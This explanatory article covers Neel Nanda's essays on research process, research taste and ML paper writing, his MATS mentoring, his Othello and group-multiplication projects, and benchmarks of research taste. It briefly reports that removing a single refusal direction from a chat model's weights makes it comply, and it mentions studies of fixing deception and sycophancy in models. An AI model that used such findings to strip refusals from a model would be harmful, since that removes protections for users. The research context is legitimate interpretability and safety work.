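# Neel Nanda's essays on research process, mindset and writing machine-learning papers

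## The essays and the mentoring behind them

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In April and May 2025 he published three essays on how he does research and a fourth on how to write papers in machine learning (ML). In them he wrote down the advice he had been giving the junior researchers he mentored. By that summer he had mentored about 50, mostly through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers.

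Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model works by examining its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes each time it processes an input). Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described it more loosely as trying to figure out why AI models do what they do. For example, Nanda and his scholars found that a chat model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations, roughly one pattern among the many the model could form, and that removing this direction from the weights makes the model comply.

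Nanda recounts in *About Me* that he took a mathematics degree at Cambridge, tried quantitative finance and several AI safety internships, and then worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. He also wrote TransformerLens, a software library that many newcomers use for their first experiments.

His advice reflects the field he works in, where experiments are quick and cheap. A beginner can download an open model, rent a graphics processor and have a result within minutes, and Nanda thinks someone exploring a new problem should often be making a fresh plot every few minutes. A bad idea wastes only an afternoon, so he can tell people to run many experiments without agonising over which is best, and to develop judgement by making predictions and seeing which fail. Following that advice would take much more time and money if each experiment were a clinical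 trial or a training run lasting months. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says he wrote for interpretability researchers and hopes the advice also suits any empirical science with short feedback loops, meaning that researchers soon learn how a decision turned out.

The field is also young, and its aims keep changing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's whole mechanism, in favour of problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Researchers disagree even about basic facts. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, October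 2026) reported that Nanda disagreed with Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who now holds that most of a network's neurons are readable. Advice about what to work on therefore becomes outdated quickly. The four essays mostly discuss how to decide what to do next rather than which topics to study, so they will probably stay useful for longer.

### The four essays and the September guide

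1. *How I Think About My Research Process: Explore, Understand, Distill*, 26 April 2025. Nanda divides a project into four stages, from choosing a problem to writing up the answer, and gives each stage its own goal.
2. *My Research Process: Key Mindsets*. Here he describes the attitudes he thinks a researcher needs throughout: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast.
3. *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste*. He tries to pin down what people mean by research taste, the judgement behind open-ended research decisions, and how someone could get more of it.
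4. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, 12 May 2025. This one assumes that the technical work exists and deals with turning it into a paper that readers will understand, remember and have good reason to believe.

The essays on mindsets and taste came out between the two dates given. Nanda ended the essay on taste by promising another on choosing a problem, which does not seem to have appeared. In March 2026 the Alignment Forum listed four posts in the sequence. The fourth was the paper-writing essay, and none was about problem choice. The omission is odd because choosing a problem is the first of his own stages.

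On the same list, in March 2026, the essays had scores of 23, 20, 14 and 29, and one comment in total. The essay on stages had reached a score of 45 on the Effective Altruism Forum by June 2025.

In September 2025 Nanda followed the essays with a much longer guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*. Part of it is a curriculum listing the mathematics, coding exercises and techniques a beginner needs. The rest restates the essays' advice, usually with specific numbers. He advises beginners to spend at most one full-time month, about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they should work in sprints of one or two weeks, abandoning the project after each sprint unless it looks really promising. In the April essay he had told researchers to keep asking whether they were getting enough information per unit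 of time. In the guide he tells them to try another approach after two hours of learning nothing.

The guide also partly makes up for the missing essay. Nanda explains how to generate a long list of project ideas and prune it, but he mainly advises beginners to take a problem from a mentor or extend someone else's paper instead. He also renamed the "moving fast" mindset "productivity" because he suspected the old name had confused people. He marked the passages on using language models as likely to become outdated quickly, and in December 2025 he added a pointer to his team's new pragmatic direction.

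Nanda hedges all this advice fairly heavily. In the essay on stages he writes that his way "isn't the definitive way to do research", that his own experience colours it throughout, and that it may not work for the reader. He presents the mindsets as ideals and does not claim to live up to them. In the guide he says that by "mistake" he means something he often sees people do and thinks is suboptimal for them. The caveats in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* are more specific. His experience is mostly with interpretability papers, he expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of ML but only some of it to other fields, and he cares more about finding the truth than about getting into conferences. He concedes that he is fortunate in this, and that other people's careers do depend on publishing.

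Nanda credits Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, as his co-author on the first essay. He gave it a long voice memo and about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of his old blog posts, so the essay is partly the model's summary of things he had already written or dictated. He does not say how much of the wording is the model's.

### The MATS stream

MATS is a nonprofit that had 631 alumni by August 2026. It divides its programme into streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. Nanda's stream has an unusually long selection process, and he does much of his teaching during it. The process ran as follows for the cohort that began work in January 2026.

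Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose, then sent Nanda a write-up. They could spend two more hours on an executive summary, and general reading beforehand did not count towards the limit. Nanda wanted the write-up to teach him something new by clearly explaining a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. He urged applicants to use language models, but warned that he would reject documents that read like machine-made slop.

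About 32 people advanced to a paid five-week online phase. For the first three weeks they worked part-time, reading, going to talks and trying small projects with one another. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose the final group largely on the results. About 8 people then came to Berkeley for a 12-week research phase, again in pairs, with each pair aiming to produce a paper. Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours in total, and answered some questions on Slack.

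The summer 2026 round kept the same structure and numbers. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, listed an online phase from 2 February to 6 March and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August. Applications to Nanda's stream open earlier than those to other streams to make room for the extra phase.

The subject matter did change. According to his MATS profile, Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024, and by 2026 the pragmatic approach defined his stream. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that they might study a model's internals or read and edit its written reasoning, whichever suited the problem. Some of the people Nanda turned down after the sprint still had a chance at a place, because Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda, was interviewing them for his own stream.

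MATS as a whole was growing, and it added a third yearly cohort in autumn 2026. For the January 2027 cohort, it planned to give applicants to its empirical track standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill before any mentor reviewed their applications.

Nanda thinks 18 hours of supervision can make a big difference to a paper because research mixes two sorts of skill. Coding and running experiments take up most of the day, and the scholars do that themselves. Judgement about which problem to pick, when to give up on it, or whether an experiment settles the question takes years to acquire because feedback is slow, but it takes little time to use, so a supervisor can provide it in a weekly meeting. A supervisor can also point to papers the scholars have missed and look for holes in their results. When he began supervising, Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly check-in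 helped, and he counts pressing people to drop a failing project among the most valuable things he does. His scholars have told him that he is good at generating ideas and finding flaws, but also that he expects a lot of independence and can be blunt.

The results look impressive. In August 2025 Nanda counted 50 junior researchers mentored over three years, more than 30 papers from MATS scholars, and 15 papers at top conferences. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five of the eight scholars in that summer's cohort had minimal interpretability experience when they arrived.

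### Why the record cannot test the advice

Those numbers are weak evidence at best that the essays help, mainly because of selection. Nanda chooses his scholars by setting applicants a research task, keeping the best 32 or so, watching them do research for two more weeks, and keeping the best quarter of those. People who pass would probably write good papers under many supervisors, perhaps under none. Their lack of background in interpretability doesn't change this much, because the sprint tests research ability directly.

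Besides advice, the scholars get Nanda's judgement on their own project every week, which he says is the main thing a supervisor has to give. They also get a stipend, a partner and three months with little else to do. Their tools have been improving too. Nanda wrote in the September guide that one recent set of scholars was strikingly better than the set six months before, and he attributed a good part of the difference to better language models for coding.

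Nanda had already supervised more than 20 papers when he published the first essay, and he drew on that experience for its advice, so those papers can't also serve as an independent check on the advice.

Conference papers are a doubtful measure here because Nanda says he puts truth ahead of acceptance. He thinks many published papers are misleading or plainly false, and he is sure that at least one he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. An acceptance doesn't show whether a scholar found something true or only convinced a few reviewers.

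The online phase comes a little closer to a test, since participants get his resources and general advice but much less of his time. The median participant rated it 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In one cohort, five participants who did not advance found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped another eight to ten write up their sprint projects as papers. But the participants had already passed a first round of selection, the rating is their own, and he again helped with the papers.

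A fairer comparison would be between the scholars who barely made the final eight and the people who barely missed it. Nanda admits that his assessments are very noisy, so the two groups should be close in ability, and any large gap in their later work would be hard to attribute to selection. The comparison would still measure the combined effect of money, time, partner and supervisor, while someone who reads the essays at home gets the advice without the weekly meeting.

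## Running a project, from first experiments to a tested hypothesis

Nanda divides a research project into four stages: ideation (choosing a problem), exploration (learning enough about it to have a hypothesis), understanding (testing the hypothesis) and distillation (reducing the findings to a few claims and writing them up). He expects researchers to sometimes return to an earlier stage. A strange result during testing often means the hypothesis was badly posed, and the right response is to explore again.

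### Ideation

The goal is to find a problem worth working on. A beginner can borrow one, but *How I Think About My Research Process* also allows for a long search across several areas. Nanda recommends that people who want to practise finding their own problems open a blank document, set aside at least an hour and write down 20 or more ideas without worrying about quality. They then score each idea out of ten by gut feeling and look harder at the top few. For each of these, they ask what success would look like and how surprised they would be if a month's work turned up nothing interesting. They also consider what skills, data and computing power the idea needs, and what the closest earlier work has already done.

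Nanda gives no test for when ideation is over. In practice it ends once the researcher has something to run a first experiment on, and the usual failure is never getting that far because they are waiting to find the best project. He thinks beginners won't find the best project anyway, and that better ideas come from working on an ordinary one. He also sees some people cling to a first project they probably chose badly, and others switch so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

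### Exploration

The goal at this stage is to gather information, which Nanda calls "gaining surface area". The opening question can be as loose as what changes inside a language model when developers fine-tune it for chat. The researcher reads the model's outputs and the dataset, rewords prompts, plots the same numbers in different ways and tries the standard tools. Nanda suggests that anyone who runs out of ideas set a five-minute timer and list things they are curious about. He also recommends keeping a log, plus a separate document of the most striking results, where connections are easier to spot.

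Junior researchers often stall at this point, and Nanda thinks they have misjudged which stage they are in. They believe they should already have a clear goal, a hypothesis and an obvious next step, so they feel bad and don't know what to do when they have none of these. But nobody has them at the start, and he says that working out what is going on, and what the plan should be, often takes more than half of a project. Because of this mistake, they look for an experiment that would settle a hypothesis before they have one, instead of asking what they could learn in the next ten minutes, which they can nearly always answer.

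Nanda bases this diagnosis on his experience as a supervisor. It is plausible, though some beginners are surely stuck for more ordinary reasons, such as not knowing the background. He suggests that those who lack the background take half a day off to learn it.

People from other fields may find exploration even stranger. One LessWrong reader contrasted Nanda's process with humanities research, recalling a thesis adviser in US-Soviet relations who kept a note on his monitor that read "What is the argument?" Nanda asks much the same question, but only at distillation. Someone who learned to ask it at the start of a project would probably feel the discomfort Nanda describes.

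Exploration ends when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would show it to be true or false. Nanda warns against moving on as soon as one plausible hypothesis turns up, since it may not explain every anomaly, and says researchers should normally give most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet". But in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he also said that people with no idea what is going on struggle to notice surprises, and that having two rival hypotheses may be best.

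### Time limits and reviews

Exploration can also fail because the researcher spends days on one odd result, or tries many things too superficially for any to become interesting. Most of Nanda's working rules are meant to help researchers notice either problem early.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every few minutes | Make a new plot, if the experiments run that fast |
| Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes | Stop and think of alternatives that might give information faster |
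| Every hour or two | Step back and check for progress |
| After two hours without learning anything, in a mini-project of one to five days | Change approach; after two or three dead ends, feel free to change problem |
| After five hours without learning anything, in a larger project | Probably change approach |
| After two days without learning anything, in a larger project | Seriously consider changing project |
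| At least once a day | Check that the current task is still the most important one |
| Once a week | Do a longer review |
| After one or two weeks | End the sprint, review it for an hour or two, and change project unless it is going very well |

Nanda gives no data to support these numbers. The limits of two hours, five hours and two days restart each time the researcher learns something, so a long project that keeps producing information never reaches them.

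He also writes down his goals for the whole project (months), for the current part of it (weeks), and for the next few days. In the weekly review, he suggests asking what took the most time, what got in the way, which mistakes a change of habit could prevent, and what is still confusing. A written plan with time estimates helps, mainly because it exposes uncertainties. He would spend at most a few hours on it and expects to depart from it. Between reviews, he advises carrying out the plan without worrying whether it is the best one.

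Another LessWrong reader wrote standing instructions for a coding agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, taking the research principles mainly from Nanda's first essay. The reader kept revising the instructions until Claude Sonnet 3.7 could run a variation on a published experiment, given only a link to the code and a short request. The experiment was on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. The agent had failed under the older, simpler instructions. The reader said that they had not tested the effect systematically, and that Cursor had since changed its own instructions to the agent. Rerunning a known experiment also requires no exploration, so even a careful test on this task would not have tested most of what the essay covers.

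### Understanding

Once the researcher has a hypothesis, the next step is to test it. One of Nanda's examples is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the special marker that ends a turn. Ideally, an experiment at this stage separates several plausible explanations, checks a prediction that wasn't obvious in advance, and is practical to run, though he admits that few experiments do all three. To come up with one, he imagines that the hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true, and looks for a consequence he could check. Before running anything, he would spend five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false. It can also help to imagine an obnoxious sceptic and ask which result that person couldn't argue with.

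He finds it useful to think about evidence in Bayesian terms, though usually without the numbers. For two hypotheses A and B and an observation E, the rule is:

odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B)

Suppose a simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones using only a model's activations. This could be because the model represents truth (A), as a researcher might hope, or because the false statements in the dataset happen to use different words (B). If the classifier had a 90% chance of succeeding under A and an 80% chance under B, its success multiplies the odds of A over B by only 1.125. People tend to overlook this because they ask only whether the result fits A. Repeating the test on statements with matched wording could shift the odds much further.

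The usual failure is too little scepticism, which Nanda says doesn't feel like a failure at the time: "It just feels like doing research." He often dismisses a paper because he can see a boring explanation that its authors never tested. He estimates, without a sample or count, that at least half of all papers are basically useless for lack of scepticism. He is especially suspicious of exciting results because he thinks most true results are dull, while a fair share of false ones are exciting.

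Understanding ends when the researcher is fairly convinced either way. Convincing a sceptical outsider takes more, and Nanda leaves that to distillation.

### Where the mindsets conflict

Nanda's three mindsets (truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast) apply differently at different stages. Choosing a problem is almost entirely a matter of prioritisation. During exploration, speed matters most, and truth-seeking mainly means thinking creatively about what else could explain the data. Believing something false for a day or two does little harm as long as the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. In the understanding stage, Nanda wants numbers instead of anecdotes, and any case studies chosen at random. Moving fast at this stage mostly means failing fast, by looking for the experiment that would most quickly show whether the idea is doomed.

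The mindsets also conflict. Rushed code has bugs that waste more time than rushing saved, and Nanda has no formula for the right balance. He points out that some ways of going faster don't make the work sloppier, such as trying code on a small model first or writing a function for a recurring chore. If a language model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing.

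Prioritising means dropping weak directions, but someone who switches constantly learns nothing. Nanda says some people need to hear that they should switch more and others that they should persist, and that readers probably know which advice applies to them. This seems optimistic, because by his own account people can't feel their own lack of scepticism, and they may be no better at noticing their own stubbornness. Fixed time limits help a little, because they make researchers decide whether to continue.

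A researcher can also be sceptical too early. Someone who won't think through what an unproven idea would imply can't design a good test of it. The researcher has to take the idea seriously long enough to derive a prediction from it, then doubt it again when the result comes in.

### The Othello project

Nanda has published an unusually full account of one project, including its false starts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had trained a small GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules, but they found the state of the board in its activations using probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a fact (here, what is on each square) from a model's activations. Linear probes, which can only detect facts stored as directions in the activations, did not work, but more complicated nonlinear ones did. Nanda found this odd because models usually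 seem to store facts as directions. His ideation stage consisted of taking up this puzzle from someone else's paper.

Nanda knew nothing about Othello and started by playing it against a computer for up to an hour. With no clear next step, he measured how much each layer of the model directly raised or lowered the score of each possible move. This suggested that a few late layers mattered most, but he then got stuck while looking at attention patterns.

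Next he tried activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two nearly identical inputs, copies one activation from one run into the other, and measures how much of the difference in output this restores. Nanda wanted two games with similar boards but different moves. He couldn't think of a principled way to make them, so he changed the last of 30 moves, which made one square, C0, illegal for the next player. Comparing the runs left him with about ten neurons to understand, and copying one of them alone (neuron 1393 in layer 5) restored 75% of the difference in C0's score.

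He dropped everything else to look at that neuron. He first wanted to run the model on a huge number of games to see when the neuron was active, but he settled for 50 games and averaged the boards from the 30 moves where it was most active. The pattern became clear when he flipped the colours on alternate turns, to average "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The neuron responded to an opponent's piece on D1 with the current player's own piece on E2. In Othello that makes C0 a legal move, because a piece there traps the opponent's piece between two of the player's own.

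This led him to hypothesize that the model records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. A black piece would then be "mine" on black's turns and "theirs" on white's, and no single direction could mean "black" throughout the game. If so, a linear probe trained on only one player's turns should work, whereas it should still fail if the model stored the board nonlinearly. His instinct was to check more neurons first, but he was late for work and ran the test straight away. He had never trained a probe and guessed the layer and settings, but the probe worked.

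In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda estimated that the core results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and that the write-up took much longer. He was confident in the main results but expected errors in the details. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that they could control the model's behaviour by adding and subtracting vectors along the directions that probes had found. This is better evidence than a probe alone, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

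The project is only limited evidence for working fast. Nanda says that he was probably lucky, and that he has no idea whether beginners should work at this speed, because he already had a feel for which checks he could skip. Skipping them was also fairly safe here, since the probe could easily have failed and he would have noticed.

### The universality error

Another of his projects from this period went wrong, although he had made his prediction in advance. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda studied small networks trained to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. One example is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

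Nanda had already worked out that a small network used rotations to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The new proposal generalised this. A representation ρ gives each element a matrix, and multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). When c is the right answer, ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the representation has a higher trace.

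In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recalls coming up with this algorithm and feeling very confident before the key evidence was in. In the interview with The Inside View, he gave much of the credit to Sam Box and Joe Benton, who suggested representation theory when he raised the puzzle at a party. Box later sent him a first draft of the algorithm. The evidence then fitted the algorithm. The network's output scores tracked the traces, its weights and neurons seemed to contain the right matrices, and removing parts of the network suggested that it relied mainly on this mechanism.

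Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded instead that the network could do the task without needing to multiply matrices. They noticed that the inputs to individual neurons took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. In the simplest case, a coset is a set like "all reorderings that put object 1 in position 5". They argued that neurons work together to test whether the answer belongs to such a set, and that 25 of these tests, one for each object and position, identify any reordering of five objects.

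The earlier evidence had fitted because the two accounts predict much the same thing. For one basic representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that two reorderings put in the same place, so a network that counted shared cosets would also produce scores that tracked the traces. In the Bayesian terms above, the observation was about as likely under either hypothesis and should have moved the odds very little. But nobody on the first team had thought of cosets, and comparing hypotheses only helps if you have thought of the alternative. Stander and colleagues found the coset account by going back to the raw activations, which is exploration in Nanda's sense. The episode supports his warning about leaving exploration too early more than it supports any of his rules for testing. He seems to have taken the challenge well, since they thank him for telling them to "not hold back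 for fear of offending [him]".

Their own account did not hold up completely either. In one of their most striking tests, they replaced the function that sets a neuron's negative inputs to zero with one that makes them positive. This should help if neurons only need to tell zero from non-zero, and the networks' error did fall. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network that they knew could not be using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction.

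Wu's team concluded that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly without explaining how the neurons combine. In their account, the network does use representations, but through a small set of vectors that the matrices shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. They tested each explanation by trying to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network faster than they could by checking every input. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any of the 100, though Wu and colleagues concede that the way they turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They claim to understand only about half of the networks. Nanda says the explanation that replaced his also involved representation theory, a description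 that fits Wu's account at least as well as the coset one.

Researchers have since extended both lines of work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applied a looser version of cosets to clock arithmetic, where Nanda had started. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. The proof covers a simplified network that sees every possible pair during training. It supports what Chughtai, Chan and Nanda saw in individual neurons, but not their conclusion that the network multiplies matrices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the question of which representations a network will learn as an open problem, since they vary between training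 runs. Nanda no longer recommends such projects to newcomers, because he doubts that detailed findings about such artificial networks will carry over to real models.

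## Learning research taste

Nanda's advice to leave such artificial networks alone is an example of what he calls research taste, since no quick experiment could show whether he is right. He uses the term for the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher in open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. LessWrong's *Research Taste* defines it more narrowly, as the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry, and Nanda accepts that people normally use the term to mean gut feeling.

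Nanda's definition of research taste covers decisions at every stage, from which anomaly to pursue to which findings a paper should be about. He defines it this broadly because he thinks judgement is a fairly general skill, and getting better at one kind of decision often helps with the others. He offers no evidence for this, and tests of AI models in 2026 suggest that models, at least, can be good at one kind of decision without being good at another.

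Nanda breaks taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result is a distraction. He feels excited when he sees unexpected structure, and uneasy when he wants to believe a hypothesis that isn't secure yet. When he feels uneasy, he asks why and designs an experiment to target the cause. The conceptual framework is knowledge of the field, such as how language models are built and what each technique can show, and it lets a researcher explain a gut feeling or overrule it. The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter and what others have already tried. Conviction is enough belief in a direction to keep going through setbacks.

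Conviction is an odd item on this list, because people can have strong conviction and still judge badly. Nanda called it a double-edged sword in the essay on taste, and his September guide lists only the other three.

Nanda compares developing an intuition to training a neural network, which improves by seeing many examples. A researcher's examples are past decisions with known outcomes, and there are never many of them. An experiment may produce a result within hours, but it can take months to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. A mentor's answers are like labelled examples, because the junior researcher sees at once what someone more experienced would decide. Learning only from one's own projects is more like reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from late rewards. Papers are a third source of examples, plentiful but biased, since failed projects seldom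 become papers. He concludes that taste is mostly learned, though he thinks talent matters too.

### Which skills come first

In the guide, Nanda ranks research skills by how quickly a person gets feedback on them, and recommends learning them in roughly that order.

| Feedback takes | Skills | What he tells beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Start here, on throwaway projects |
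| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Practise the first two early and leave write-ups for later |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction; spotting a bad idea in advance | Lean on a mentor at first, then practise in short sprints |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas | Borrow a problem from a mentor or extend a paper |

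Nanda recommends this borrowing, which he calls "cheating". He thinks beginners should mostly ignore taste at first, because forcing it early can do harm and the skills that are faster to learn are a better base for it.

Quick feedback can be wrong, though. In the work on group multiplication, the first results seemed to confirm the algorithm, and doubts arose only after another team repeated the set-up. Nanda allows for this by classing spotting subtle misinterpretations as a slow skill, even though interpreting a plot is a fast one. A beginner could finish many short projects and feel they were improving without ever learning that they had made this kind of mistake.

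One reader of the essays reported learning the late stages first and ideation last. This matches Nanda's ranking on ideation, but he also has beginners postpone writing up. Feedback speed can't be his reason, since he ranks feedback on writing as taking only days. He seems to think a throwaway project isn't worth writing up. Someone who joins a project others have already planned may well go through the stages in the same order as that reader, and nothing in Nanda's reasoning suggests that this would be worse.

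### The exercises

Nanda suggests several ways to get feedback sooner, and credits Chris Olah, whom he worked under at Anthropic, as the inspiration for them.

1. Before meeting a mentor, write down the questions to ask and predict each answer, including the reasoning. Then ask. Wherever the answer is a surprise, find out what the mentor knew or noticed.
2. Rate the 20 or so ideas from the ideation stage before looking at the mentor's ratings, then talk through those on which the two differ most.
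3. When a mentor explains a judgement, repeat the argument back in different words and ask what is missing. Nanda says this is one of the most effective ways he has found to learn from people.
4. Read a paper's introduction and stop. Predict the methods and the main results, then read on and work out why the researchers chose differently.
5. Before starting something, write down why it seems worth doing. In the review after each sprint, ask whether the outcome was due to luck, execution or judgement.

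Here is how the second exercise might go, with invented ideas and ratings for four of the 20.

| Idea (invented) | Junior researcher | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything one layer of a model does | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Repeat the refusal experiment on a newer model | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Test a lie-detecting probe in a second language | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Compare two ways of plotting activations | 2 | 2 | 0 |

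They would spend the meeting on the first two. Suppose the mentor says that no result could finish the first project, while the second would give an answer in two days because the code already exists. The junior researcher can now ask of every later idea what would count as finishing and how soon the first result would come. If the average gap on the next list falls from 2.5 to 1.5, the junior researcher has become better at predicting this mentor, but neither of them has learned whether the mentor was right about the layer.

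### Copying errors, and confidence that comes too early

Exercises that use a mentor can also pass on the mentor's mistakes. Nanda acknowledges that many mentors aren't great researchers, and that some have taste better suited to another field. He says that what to do about this is "kind of up to you". The exercises implicitly offer a better answer by asking for the mentor's reasons as well as the verdict. A junior researcher can check a reason, such as the claim that someone has already run the experiment, but can do little with a score alone.

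The exercise with papers has a similar weakness, because it trains people to predict what researchers did, whether or not it was the right choice. Nanda warns that beginners too readily assume every choice in a paper had a good reason. Reviewing one's own projects avoids copying anyone, but someone who finishes a few a year will struggle to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

Nanda also says that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their ideas are good, and that he often mentors newcomers who are too attached to a flawed one. He is fairly relaxed about this because overconfidence gets people to do more research, and he thinks it can be a good lesson to pursue a seemingly brilliant idea once or twice and watch it fail. He wants newcomers to write down their predictions, act confident enough to keep working, and regularly step back to ask whether they should stop. But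 if an idea is wrong in a way the researcher never tests for, the project will look like a success and leave them more confident than before.

### How well experienced researchers agree

Measuring research taste requires a standard of good judgement, and most attempts use other people's opinions. MATS had about 394 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort evaluate a hypothetical research direction. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, MATS examined whether their scores predicted whom mentors would rank. This is a sensible check for admissions, but it identifies good taste only if the mentors have good taste themselves.

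*TastyBench* (2025) adopted Nanda's definition nearly word for word and divided taste into strategic (which problem to work on) and tactical (how to work on it). It tested strategic taste by asking language models to predict, from summaries, which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but the team suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure. Nanda would probably agree, since he thinks his field has fads that last a year or so, and a paper that follows one can gather citations quickly.

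In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) relied on researchers' judgement instead. They had a language model write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not been in that researcher's discussion.

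Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements the researcher was strongly confident in, but stayed around chance for the rest. This suggests that one researcher's score after a single reading is a very noisy label for Nanda's exercises, though a more experienced mentor might be more consistent. The result also supports the part of the exercise where the two people talk, and suggests asking mentors how sure they are.

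For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. If all 19 had been guessing, one might well have reached 60% by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when given longer to reason, which is some evidence of real skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

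A LessWrong reader objected in the comments on *TASTE* that the people, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. The team accepted that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

The benchmark tests one part of Nanda's definition, judging ideas that someone else has already written down. It doesn't test whether a person or model can come up with ideas, notice an interesting anomaly or design the next experiment. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' past judgements, the models often just noted which techniques each researcher liked. A junior researcher who tries to learn from a mentor by predicting their answers could easily do the same.

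### When feedback is fast

AI systems do much better when they can try an idea and see its score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its score on several benchmarks and tried again.

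For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Scoring was harsh, since a method got zero unless it improved every benchmark. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

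The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues point out. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people never saw how their ideas performed. The people therefore had to rely on taste, which the agents could mostly do without because each mistake set them back only half an hour. This fits Nanda's account quite well, since he thinks taste matters most where feedback is slow. The study tests tactical judgement only in combination with a great deal of search, and it does not test the choice of problem, because people had already picked the failures and the benchmarks.

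Much of safety research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important tasks in the field are vague and hard to supervise, so people and AI agents could both miss a systematic error and become wrongly confident. Nanda describes the same danger in people when he warns that too little scepticism feels like ordinary research.

### Putting a number on taste

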